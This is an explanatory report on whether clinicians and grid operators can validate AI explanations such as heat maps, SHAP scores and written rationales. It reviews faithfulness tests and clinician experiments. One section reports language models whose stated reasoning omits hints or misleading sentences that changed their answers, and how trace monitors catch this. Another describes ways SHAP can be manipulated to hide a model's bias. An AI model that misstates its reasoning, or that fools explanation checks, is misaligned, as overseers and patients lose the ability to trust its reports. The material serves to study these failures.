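# Operators who cannot validate AI explanations in medicine and critical infrastructure

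## What is an AI explanation report, and what would it mean to validate one?

Many of the AI systems that advise people in hospitals, power-grid control rooms and air traffic centres give a reason along with their advice. An explanation report is whatever such a system shows its operator (the person who acts on its output in live work) as the reason for that output or as an account of how the system works in general. The research field behind these reports is called explainable AI, or XAI. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, date its present form to 2016, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, began funding methods for explaining models too complex for anyone to read directly.

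A physician on a night shift in an emergency department is looking at the chest X-ray of a patient with fever and shortness of breath. The software displays "pneumonia, 85%" next to the image and overlays a heat map that is yellow at the base of the left lung and fades to blue. The physician has a few minutes to decide whether to start antibiotics, order a CT scan or look for another cause. The heat map is supposed to help the physician notice if the software has made a mistake.

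The case is invented, but it resembles real experiments and commercial tools. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which clinicians saw X-rays of patients with respiratory failure, a model's rating for pneumonia and two other diseases and, in half the sample, a heat map. One commercial tool, Lunit Insight CXR, marks suspicious areas, labels them and attaches a likelihood between 1% and 100%, according to *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*. Another product, used in the emergency department of a hospital in Mardin, Türkiye, draws a coloured box and a confidence score on each X-ray as it arrives, according to *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*. The Lunit tool's ten findings, listed in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, do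 not include pneumonia, but they do include consolidation, meaning lung tissue that has filled with fluid or other material. Pneumonia is a clinical diagnosis that also depends on symptoms and laboratory results, so the physician still has to make the diagnosis even if the tool reads the image perfectly.

### What the operator sees

A heat map, also called a saliency map, is an overlay marking the regions of an image said to have influenced the model's output. Grad-CAM is a widely used method for drawing one. An image network passes an X-ray through layers of pattern detectors, and Grad-CAM calculates how much a small change in each detector of the last such layer would raise the pneumonia score. It then adds up the detectors' activity, weighted by those amounts, and stretches the result over the X-ray. The map is coarse because that layer is coarse, and *PulmoX-Net*, a paper on a chest X-ray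 classifier, treats its Grad-CAM maps as rough localisation and not as outlines of disease. Other methods get their weights differently. Ablation CAM, for example, removes parts of the model in turn and measures the effect on the prediction. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of Ablation CAM and one other method at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

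When the input is a table of measurements, the operator more often gets feature attributions, which score each input by how much it pushed the output up or down. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) names two common techniques, SHAP and LIME. SHAP divides the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. If the average prediction is 30% and this patient's is 85%, the attributions for temperature, oxygen level, age and the other inputs add up to 55 percentage points. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around the one case and reports the simple model's weights.

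Some systems instead show similar past cases or a counterfactual, a version of the case that would have produced a different answer. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* suggests that physicians may find such contrasts especially useful because they resemble how a person would argue for one diagnosis over another. Large language models (LLMs) add written rationales, which give reasons in ordinary language and read much like a colleague's note.

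Lago and colleagues also count a confidence figure as a form of explanation, though it contains no reason. The "85%" means something definite only if about 85 of every 100 patients who get that score have pneumonia, and nobody can establish that from a single patient. The physician would have to consult documents about the system as a whole, such as model cards or the "model facts" sheets that Abgrall and colleagues recommend. These describe what the model is for, which patients supplied the data, how accurate it was in testing and where it is likely to fail.

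Most of these reports are post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces after the model has given its output. The alternative is an interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, which is simple enough that a person can follow the actual calculation, so the calculation is itself the explanation. Afroogh and colleagues argue that if a post-hoc explanation matched a complex model completely, the model would no longer be a black box and would need no explaining, so every post-hoc explanation is either inaccurate or of unknown accuracy. This is slightly overstated, because a heat map can correctly show which region mattered and leave out everything else, which makes it incomplete rather than false. But they are right to put the burden of proof on whoever supplies the map.

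### Why systems explain themselves at all

The best argument for explanations is that they have exposed bad models. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that used a priest's visit as a strong sign of imminent death. They also describe how researchers found that some models built to detect COVID-19 on chest images relied on the letter "R" that technicians place beside the right side of the body. Accuracy figures from the hospitals that supplied the models' data would not have revealed either flaw, and both could cause harm once the models were used in hospitals with different practices.

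People studying the models made those discoveries, not clinicians on shift. The same holds outside medicine. In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman reports that a 2020 study of 20 organisations using explanation methods found that most used them internally, as sanity checks for their engineers. The engineers wanted to find and repair faults, whereas an operator cannot repair the model and wants to know whether to act on its current output.

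Vendors and hospitals have other reasons to provide explanations. Explanations may win the trust of staff who would otherwise ignore a useful tool. They also matter for accountability, because a doctor who signs for a decision may have to justify it to a patient or a court. Regulators ask for them as well. In the United States, for example, some decision-support software can stay outside medical-device regulation only if it lets a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software that analyses X-rays counts as a device even if it meets this condition.

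Nearly all of this assumes that a recipient can check the report's contents. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of clinicians, patients, students and other staff at Geneva University Hospitals what they needed to know about clinical AI. The panel rated human review of automated decisions as the most critical item, with 84% of participants supporting it. The panel was small and self-selected, but the wish for human review is surely common, and it leaves open what the reviewer is meant to verify.

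### Three different checks

Validating the report on the physician's screen can mean checking whether the model's output is right, whether the stated reasons are medically sound, or whether the report accurately describes what the model did. People often confuse these checks, but each requires different information, and a report can pass any one and fail the other two.

Checking the output means finding out whether the patient has pneumonia. The physician can do much of this without the heat map, by listening to the chest, taking a history, looking at the blood results, or ordering another scan. *When the Diaphragm Deceives*, a case report from an emergency department with no radiologist on site, describes a successful check, in which an ultrasound examination confirmed the fluid that the software had flagged beneath a lung. The X-ray alone is less reliable. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance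 and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* cites a study in which X-rays revealed only 43.5% of the lung opacities that CT showed in the same patients, and another in which emergency physicians caught between 20% and 64.9% of abnormalities, depending on the type, when measured against senior radiologists. So a physician who looks at the image again and sees nothing has not shown that the software is wrong. A better answer may require waiting an hour for a CT scan or two days to see whether the antibiotics work.

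Clinicians seem to want help with this check more than with the others. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it built a system to predict cerebral palsy from videos of infants. The clinicians came to trust the system once a simple graph let them compare its predictions with their own assessments, and they did not need an account of the model's inner workings. Only three clinicians and nine infants took part, so the finding is preliminary.

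A physician can check the reasons in seconds by looking at whether the colour falls where a doctor would look. This measures plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader, whether or not it is accurate. For *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps this way and gave them an average of 4.39 out of 5, but noted that the colour had settled on an image artefact in 9% of them. All 100 came from X-rays that the model had classified correctly, so the ratings cannot show whether an odd-looking map is a warning of a wrong answer. Even a sensible-looking map shows only where the influence lay. Colour over the left lung base does not show what in that patch raised the score, which might have been consolidation or the edge of a breathing tube.

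The remaining check is for faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. Researchers in the field routinely distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because readers take it for the model's reasoning and act on it.

The physician cannot tell from the map alone whether it faithfully shows what the model used. If the map highlights the lung, the model may have used the lung, or it may have based its score on something the map doesn't show. If the map highlights the shoulder bones and is faithful, it reveals a bad model. The University of Michigan team deliberately built such a model by training it to predict age and presenting its output as a pneumonia rating, and the map highlighted the bones. If the map over the bones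 is unfaithful, the model may be sound, and the physician may reject a correct diagnosis.

*Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022) draws on a study with 30 neurosurgeons. It concludes that clinicians judge an AI suggestion by how reasonable its explanation looks, and tacitly assume that the explanation is faithful to the model. It therefore recommends testing faithfulness before asking clinicians for their opinion. Otherwise, a developer who picks the most convincing explanation maps may choose ones that make wrong predictions look right.

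### What a faithfulness test involves

Lago and colleagues describe several tests. One replaces the model's learned parameters with random numbers and draws the heat map again; if the map hardly changes, it does not depend on what the model learned. Another applies the explanation method to a transparent model, such as a decision tree, whose reasoning is already known. A deletion test removes the features the explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. To run this test on the X-ray on the physician's screen, somebody would have to blank out the yellow patch, run the model on the altered image and see whether the 85% falls.

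Written rationales allow a version of the same test. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, had LLMs answer medical exam questions and name five clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted the concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. The score is a simple fraction:

faithfulness score = (cited concepts whose removal changes the answer) ÷ (all cited concepts)

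In one question about a newborn with several malformations, removing the heart defect changed the model's answer but removing the facial features did not, although the model had cited both. Three of the five concepts changed the answer when removed, for a score of 0.6. The average score across six models was 0.233. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge as weaknesses of the method that deleting a phrase can also make the case incoherent and that a model may fall back on general knowledge when a detail is missing.

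*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers cannot observe a language model's decision process, so they assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different things. But all the tests above intervene on the input, the parameters or the model itself, and reading the explanation more carefully is no substitute for that. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that checklists can verify what a model stated but not why it stated it.

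This is why medical expertise does not help much with faithfulness. Twenty years of reading chest X-rays teach a radiologist what pneumonia looks like, and nothing about which pixels moved a particular network's score. For the pneumonia case the division of labour looks roughly like this:

| | Is the output right? | Are the reasons good ones? | Is the report faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (emergency physician) | Partly, with examination, blood tests and further scans; minutes to days | Partly, at a glance | No |
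| Specialist (radiologist) | Better, from a trained reading and earlier images | Yes, as far as the map goes | No, without access to the model |
| Hospital data scientist | For past patients in bulk, not for this one | Only with a clinician's help | Partly, if the contract allows test runs on altered images |
| Developer | On test data, rarely on this hospital's patients | Only with a clinician's help | Best placed, though the tests are indirect |

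The boundary at the bottom of the first row is less clear for an LLM that answers through a chat window, because any physician can delete a detail and ask again. One retry proves little, since the same model may give different answers to the same question. If the model cites five reasons, checking each one takes at least five more queries while the patient waits.

Grid software might recommend taking load off a line and list the inputs that weighed most. The dispatcher could test the recommendation in a network simulation, if one is running and a few minutes remain, and could judge from experience whether those inputs are sensible grounds for worry. But the dispatcher cannot tell from the control desk whether the list matches the software's own calculation, just as a clinician cannot tell from the emergency department.

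### Reliance and the capacity to validate

Ultimately, what operators do with the advice matters most. Bjelogrlic and colleagues define appropriate reliance as accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Overreliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is overriding correct advice. A physician who always follows the software will fail different patients than one who never looks at it.

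Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's advice over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, is one cause of overreliance. The FDA guidance divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where the user follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where the user fails to act because no prompt appeared. The heat map can't prevent the simplest omissions, because if the software misses the pneumonia and gives no alert, there may be no map to inspect. The agency also expects the bias to grow when decisions are urgent, since the user has too little time to weigh other information.

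Validation capacity is the demonstrated ability of a person or an organisation to tell sound explanations from unsound ones in the time available. It cannot be inferred from a job title or a training certificate. A hospital that tested its heat maps for faithfulness before buying the software could have this capacity even if no physician on the night shift does. Without such a test, the physician looking at the yellow patch can judge whether it is in a believable place, and can examine the patient.

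## Can the explanation itself be wrong?

An explanation can mislead even when the software that produces it works as designed. Most explanation methods measure something narrow and technical, and an operator who takes the result as the reason for the model's output can wrongly predict what the model would do if one finding changed. More simply, a heat map may hardly depend on the model at all, or a written rationale may omit whatever determined the answer.

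### How SHAP divides the credit

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the inputs are the players, and they share the gap between this patient's prediction and a baseline, usually the average prediction. SHAP starts with no inputs known, reveals them one at a time and records how far the expected prediction moves as each one arrives. The movement depends on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The score for input i is

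φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes i. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected prediction given only those inputs. The factor with the factorials is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only these scores meet all three of the following conditions: the scores add up to the prediction, a missing input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. Older methods violate at least one of these conditions. But scores that add up to the prediction can still fail to show how the inputs combine.

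Suppose a hospital's sepsis warning runs on one of two models. Model A gives a risk of 1 if the patient has both fever and raised lactate (a blood marker of poor circulation), and 0 otherwise. Model B adds 0.5 for each finding. To explain the risk for a patient with both, the explanation method starts from the risk of 0 for a patient with neither, adds the findings one at a time, and averages each finding's contribution over the two possible orders. In Model A, whichever finding is added second raises the risk from 0 to 1, so each averages 0.5. In Model B, each finding adds 0.5 in either order, so the explanation is identical.

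| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with both findings | 1 | 1 |
| Risk without the fever | 0 | 0.5 |
| SHAP score for fever | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP score for lactate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect of each finding by itself | 0 | 0.5 |
| Effect of the combination | 1 | 0 |

If the clinician doubts the thermometer and disregards the fever, Model A's risk drops to 0 and the alarm has no basis, while Model B's risk drops only to 0.5. The clinician might read "fever: 0.5" as the amount the risk would fall without the fever. That is correct only for Model B, and the report doesn't show which model is running.

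The exact tie depends on the baseline. SHAP could instead start from the average prediction. If half of all patients had fever, half had raised lactate, and the two were unrelated, it would then give each finding 0.375 in Model A and 0.25 in Model B. The reports would differ, but neither number would match the effect of removing the fever, which would lower the prediction by 1 in Model A and by 0.5 in Model B.

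Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) used almost the same example to defend SHAP in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. They showed 34 people a model in which fever and cough together raised a patient's risk from an average of 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an even split. That does seem a fair way to assign credit, but a clinician who doubts the thermometer needs to know how much the risk score would change if the patient had no fever.

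The same paper proposes SHAP interaction values as a remedy, and these are shown in the last two rows of the table. With two inputs, the effect of the combination is the prediction with both findings, minus the predictions with each one alone, plus the prediction with neither. That gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for Model A and 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 for Model B, so the two reports now differ. However, this kind of explanation can be very long. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (2024) compared methods on individual patients, and one that scores every combination of inputs took 30 minutes and returned 2,516 coefficients. Its own method groups only the inputs that interact strongly, and the fast version takes less than a second. For one patient, it showed a joint effect of age, diabetes and hypertension that ordinary SHAP had included in a high score for being 55.

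Interactions between inputs can also lead SHAP to give a score of zero to the input that determines the output. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a model with two yes/no inputs. If the first is present, the output is 1 regardless of the second. If the first is absent, the output is 1.5 with the second and −0.5 without it. When both are present, the first input alone determines the output, yet SHAP gives it a score of 0 and gives 0.25 to the second, which makes no difference. The first input scores 0 because its effects cancel when the inputs are revealed in different orders. If all four combinations are equally common, revealing the first input before the second raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and revealing it after the second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1.

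The arithmetic correctly divides up the difference from the average, but an operator who sees a zero will conclude that the input did not matter. Létoffé and colleagues constructed their examples deliberately, so the examples prove that such zeros can occur, in smooth continuous models as well as in small tables, but do not show how often they occur in a hospital.

Their alternative keeps the averaging but sets v(S) to 1 if fixing the inputs in S guarantees the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. An input then scores zero exactly when it cannot affect the prediction. They ranked inputs by both methods on 11 datasets, using 50 cases from most of them, and measured the overlap at the top of the two lists on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was below 0.5 on eight datasets and zero on images of handwritten digits. It reached 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers, so their verdict of "essentially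 no correlation" is too strong, but the methods disagree enough to matter. The corrected scores don't solve the problem in the sepsis example either. In both models, only the two findings together guarantee a risk of 1, so each finding again gets 0.5.

A more general limit applies to methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the output, and linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the two models' scores. SHAP is both. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for flexible models such as neural networks, any such method can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. The theorem leaves room for SHAP to do well on many models. The paper also finds that running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can do better, once somebody has defined exactly what they want to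 know. In the example of the doubtful thermometer, one extra run without the fever would settle the question.

### What Grad-CAM leaves out

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, set out the calculation in two equations. The first gives each detector k in the network's last layer of pattern detectors a weight, which is the average rate at which the pneumonia score y rises with the detector's activity A over all Z positions in the layer's grid:

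αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(position)

The second adds up the weighted activity at each position and replaces any negative total with zero:

heat(position) = max(0, Σ αₖ Aₖ(position))

Both steps lose information. Suppose one detector responds to dense tissue, and the network raises the pneumonia score for dense tissue in the left lung and lowers it by the same amount for dense tissue in the right. The average rate is zero, so the detector disappears from the map even though the network used it on both sides. The second equation removes everything that counted against pneumonia. Selvaraju and colleagues chose this because the maps located objects better without the negative parts, but a physician weighing two diagnoses would want to see the contrary evidence.

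The networks used a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers nearly 3 centimetres of a chest X-ray 40 centimetres wide. The sharp edge of a yellow patch may therefore have no meaning.

### Testing heat maps

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised the randomisation test, which checks whether a heat map depends on what the network learned. They scrambled a trained image network's weights layer by layer, from the output backwards, and redrew the map at each stage. Maps from Grad-CAM and plain gradients changed, but those from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, stayed the same however many layers they scrambled. These unchanged maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using any model.

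Their results for two further methods are more worrying for anyone who checks maps by eye. After several rounds of randomisation, the outline of a bird was still visible, even though the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer correlated with the original. A second test compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled labels, and again some maps from the useless networks looked reasonable.

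Researchers have since disputed how much a failed test proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result depends on the images and the task. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. This experiment gave no reason to prefer either method.

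Medical researchers have therefore had to repeat the tests on their own data. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a study of glaucoma detection from eye photographs, applied the shuffled-label test to several heat-map methods on 148 images. For two methods, including Guided Backpropagation, the maps from networks trained on correct labels and on shuffled labels had median correlations of around 0.5 or higher in some networks, and up to 0.75. The researchers discarded both methods. In 2026 *Signal or noise?* applied the weight test to a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from electrocardiograms. As the network lost its accuracy, correlation with the original maps fell for every method, reaching about zero for most. Saliency, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation kept some correlation after complete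 randomisation. Saliency is a plain gradient method, the kind that passed in 2018, so a hospital should not assume that a method that passes on photographs of birds will also pass on electrocardiograms.

Even a clean pass shows only that the map depends on the model in some way, and Grad-CAM passes despite all the omissions described above.

Other studies compare heat maps with radiologists' markings. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* has one of the most favourable results. On 912 CT images, the average overlap between the Grad-CAM heat maps and the lesions radiologists had outlined was 0.72 (the area the two shapes share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match). The hottest point fell inside the lesion 91% of the time and outside it in about 80 images, yet the paper reports only three to five cases in which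 the map missed a lesion or highlighted it too weakly.

Good agreement with radiologists is reassuring about the model, since a network that relied on a letter in the corner of the image would be unlikely to produce it. It is weaker evidence that the map is accurate, because the method may favour conspicuous objects and highlight a tumour whether or not the network used it. Poor agreement is as ambiguous as the map over the shoulder bones. The comparison tests the model and the explanation together, so it cannot show which of them is at fault.

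Many papers don't attempt even this. *EffAtt-LungNet*, published in October 2026, presents heat maps for microscope images of lung tissue. Unusually, it states that nobody compared the maps with pathologists' annotations and that the maps do not establish which features the model used. When the network confused two types of lung cancer, the maps still highlighted plausible-looking tissue, so a pathologist could not have caught the errors by looking for odd maps.

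### Disagreement and manipulation

Two explanation methods can rank the same patient's symptoms in opposite order. Lundberg and colleagues modified their fever-and-cough model so that cough alone added 10 points, on top of the 80 for both symptoms together. For a patient with both, SHAP assigns 35 points to cough and 30 to fever. The older Saabas method, which follows the decision tree from top to bottom and credits each branch with the change it makes, assigns 25 to cough and 40 to fever. Cough has the larger effect in this model by design, so SHAP's order is correct. For a network trained on a million patient records, there is no known correct order to check against, so an operator with two conflicting lists has no way to choose between them.

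The same method can give different explanations of the same prediction, depending on how the data are prepared. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, used SHAP to explain a model that predicted people's incomes from US census data. For one person, SHAP ranked age as the most important input. When they grouped ages into 12 bands, replaced each age with the median for its band, and ran the same model and SHAP software again, age fell to fifth place. In some tests its rank moved by as many as 20 places, and merging racial categories could reduce the score for race to almost nothing. The study used no medical data, but hospitals routinely record ages and laboratory results in bands, and whoever prepares the data may not know that this affects the explanations.

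Someone who knows that the choice of bands affects the explanation can use it to hide an input's influence. Hwang and colleagues searched for the bands that would best hide the influence of age, and could push age well down the list of influential inputs with little effect on the predictions. They also describe earlier attacks. Slack and colleagues built a model that could discriminate on real cases but appear fair on other inputs, which works because SHAP tests a model on artificial combinations of inputs as well as real people. Laberge and colleagues left the model unchanged and chose a biased sample of background cases for SHAP to use as its baseline. *The Explanation Game* (2025) shows how a designer can change what the model predicts for cases quite unlike the one under review, which shifts the averages in the SHAP formula until the influential inputs score zero.

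These are demonstrations by researchers, not evidence that any medical vendor has disguised a product. But they do mean that an attribution showing nothing wrong is weak evidence that the model is sound if the attribution's supplier had a reason to hide a problem.

### Written rationales

An LLM writes a rationale the way it writes everything else, by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text given all the text so far. It may give its reasons before the answer, as a chain of thought, or after it, as a justification. A justification will tend to support the answer however the model arrived at it, because the answer is already part of the text that the model continues. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length, produce a long reasoning trace and a shorter response for the user. Nothing in this process ensures that either text lists what affected the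 answer.

Researchers usually test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint evidently changed its answer, so they check whether its stated reasoning mentions the hint. In widely quoted results from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

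*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 newer models with publicly available weights on 498 questions, mostly outside medicine, and found rates between 39.7% and 89.9%. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. By a keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of final answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, which may go too far because a short answer leaves out most of a long trace anyway. Either way, someone who reads only the answer misses the same information. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

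*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) provides the most relevant medical evidence. The study added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. One version of the sentence gave invented clinical evidence for a wrong option, and the other simply asserted that the wrong option was correct. Real records contain similarly misleading statements, such as a mistaken diagnosis that clinicians copy from one note to the next until it reads as established history. Linzmayer and Elhadad tested two open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced, and checked whether responses to a subset of 1,153 questions mentioned the added sentence.

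| | R1-14B | OSS-120B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option after false evidence | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose the wrong option after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Response did not mention the false evidence | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Response did not mention the assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |

The bare assertion misled the models more often than the false evidence did, and they mentioned it less often. Failing to mention the misleading sentence is not always a fault, because in some of those runs the model had resisted it. But when GPT-5.4 did not mention the assertion, it had chosen the wrong option 61% of the time. Multiplying that figure by the share of runs in which it did not mention the assertion suggests that in about half of all runs with the assertion, GPT-5.4 gave the planted wrong answer without disclosing its source. Attributing the assertion to an authority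 raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 percentage points, while attributing it to the patient raised the rate by only 4.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that leaving out a hint does not make a chain of thought unfaithful. The logical point is sound, because a rationale can accurately describe some of the steps and omit what prompted them. But the experiments used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and general-knowledge questions, so they provide little direct evidence about clinical tools.

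An experiment by Linzmayer and Elhadad gives both sides some support. They took 40 reasoning traces in which R1-14B had reached the planted answer without mentioning the misleading sentence. They cut each trace at successive points, attached the first part to a copy of the question without the misleading sentence, and let the model finish 30 times. Once enough of the trace was included, the model tended to reach the planted answer again. This typically took about a third of the trace for false evidence and nearly three-quarters for bare assertions. The written reasoning therefore did influence the answer, but it also contained a bias whose source a reader could not see. A clinician would need to know that source to realise that a bad note in the record had misled the model.

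Corrupted reasoning is much easier to detect with access to the full trace. All three models mentioned the misleading sentence in at least 81% of their traces. When Linzmayer and Elhadad gave a second LLM guidance on what corrupted reasoning looks like, it caught 78% of the corrupted decisions from an open model's trace and wrongly flagged 5% of the sound ones. From the responses alone, it never caught more than 32%. The leading commercial developers withhold the full trace, so a hospital that uses their models can check only the less informative text.

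Other researchers are trying to make the rationale more faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes methods that identify which parts of the input most influence the model, then use those parts to guide the written explanation. It also warns that scores for single words miss the connections between them, such as the same name appearing in a claim and in the evidence. This is another form of the fever-and-lactate problem.

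### When an approximate explanation is good enough

Defenders of these methods can fairly reply that an explanation doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, argue that explanations let physicians detect when a model relies on artefacts or on one institution's habits, and that without them a model may be right for the wrong reason. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find bias in a dataset. They also found that untrained people could use Guided Grad-CAM to pick the stronger of two networks that had made identical predictions. Guided Grad-CAM later failed the randomisation test, so a method that helps with one task can apparently be unfit for another. Even Afroogh and colleagues, who want the field to stop basing users' trust on post-hoc explanations, accept that the tools are useful for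 debugging.

An engineer debugging a model can tolerate some wrong explanations because each one is only a lead to check. If heat maps for 500 X-rays keep highlighting the same corner, the engineer can cover that corner, rerun the model and see whether its accuracy drops. A few misleading maps among the 500 do little harm, and a false lead wastes an afternoon. An operator usually has one case, one map and no way to rerun the model, so the same error rate is much more dangerous at the bedside. An approximate explanation can still help a physician notice a part of the image they had skipped, which they can then judge directly, but it is a poor basis for deciding that the model's answer is right.

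## Do explanations help clinicians notice that the AI is wrong?

A clinician who cannot test whether a heat map reflects how the model reached its output might still benefit from the map if it looks odd when the model is wrong. Several research groups have tested this by giving clinicians AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong, with and without an explanation. In most of these experiments, the explanations made little difference to how often clinicians followed the wrong advice, and written rationales sometimes made things worse. A few studies found that explanations raised overall accuracy, but little of the gain seems to come from better detection of the AI's errors.

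### Heat maps that showed the flaw

The largest of these experiments is the University of Michigan study described earlier, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read nine vignettes describing a patient's symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results, along with a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was causing the patient's breathing trouble. The first two vignettes had no AI input and served as a baseline. The next six included AI ratings, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a biased one, and a random half of the participants also saw heat maps.

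One of the biased models was the disguised age predictor, which rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted the collarbones, ribs and spine, because low bone density is a sign of old age. A clinician could see a problem without knowing how the software drew the map or testing whether it was faithful, because pneumonia is a disease of the lungs and the map highlighted bones. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the flaw to be obvious and had expected participants to notice it and stop relying on the ratings.

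Heat maps mostly did not help clinicians notice that the AI was wrong. Without AI, clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. Heat maps therefore raised accuracy with the biased models by about 2.3 points (the figures differ by 2.2 because of rounding), which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the maps may have helped somewhat. But even a 7.2-point gain would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

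According to The Hospitalist, most of the lost accuracy was in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. For example, a patient with heart failure could be given antibiotics for an infection they don't have.

Many people missed this visible warning. Jabbour's explanation, in the University of Michigan account, is that a heat map helps only if clinicians understand both the map and what it is meant to convey. Some participants may have read the rating and barely looked at the map. Others may have seen the coloured bones without realising that they were evidence against the rating, or dismissed them as a software quirk, which is not unreasonable because stray colour often appears on maps of correct answers. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

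The study was also a web survey of clinicians (median age 34) who treat patients and do not read X-rays for a living. The baseline vignettes always came first, but fatigue is unlikely to have caused the drop in accuracy, because accuracy rose with the accurate model. The comparison between clinicians with and without heat maps is sound in any case, because the researchers assigned the heat maps at random.

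### Drug choices and doses

Choosing an antidepressant involves no image and often has no single right answer. For *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues had five experienced psychopharmacologists rate 24 drugs for each of five invented patients. A drug scored 1 if it was among the best choices, 0.5 if it was fair and 0 if it was poor. The researchers then asked 220 prescribers, most of them psychiatrists, to choose a drug in 17 scenarios, and gave each choice the experts' score.

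Twelve of the scenarios included a recommendation. The researchers wrote these themselves and presented them as machine learning output, which let them make exactly one in three wrong. In one example, the supposed system recommended venlafaxine to a patient with hypertensive heart disease, although published guidelines make it a less preferred option for such patients. The prescriber could have caught this error from the patient's description.

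Each recommendation came with either no explanation or one of three kinds. The placebo explanation was only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. The feature explanation listed four items in the patient's history that had supposedly contributed. The rule-based explanation gave relevant prescribing rules written by two experts, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

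| Explanation | Average score with right advice | Average score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

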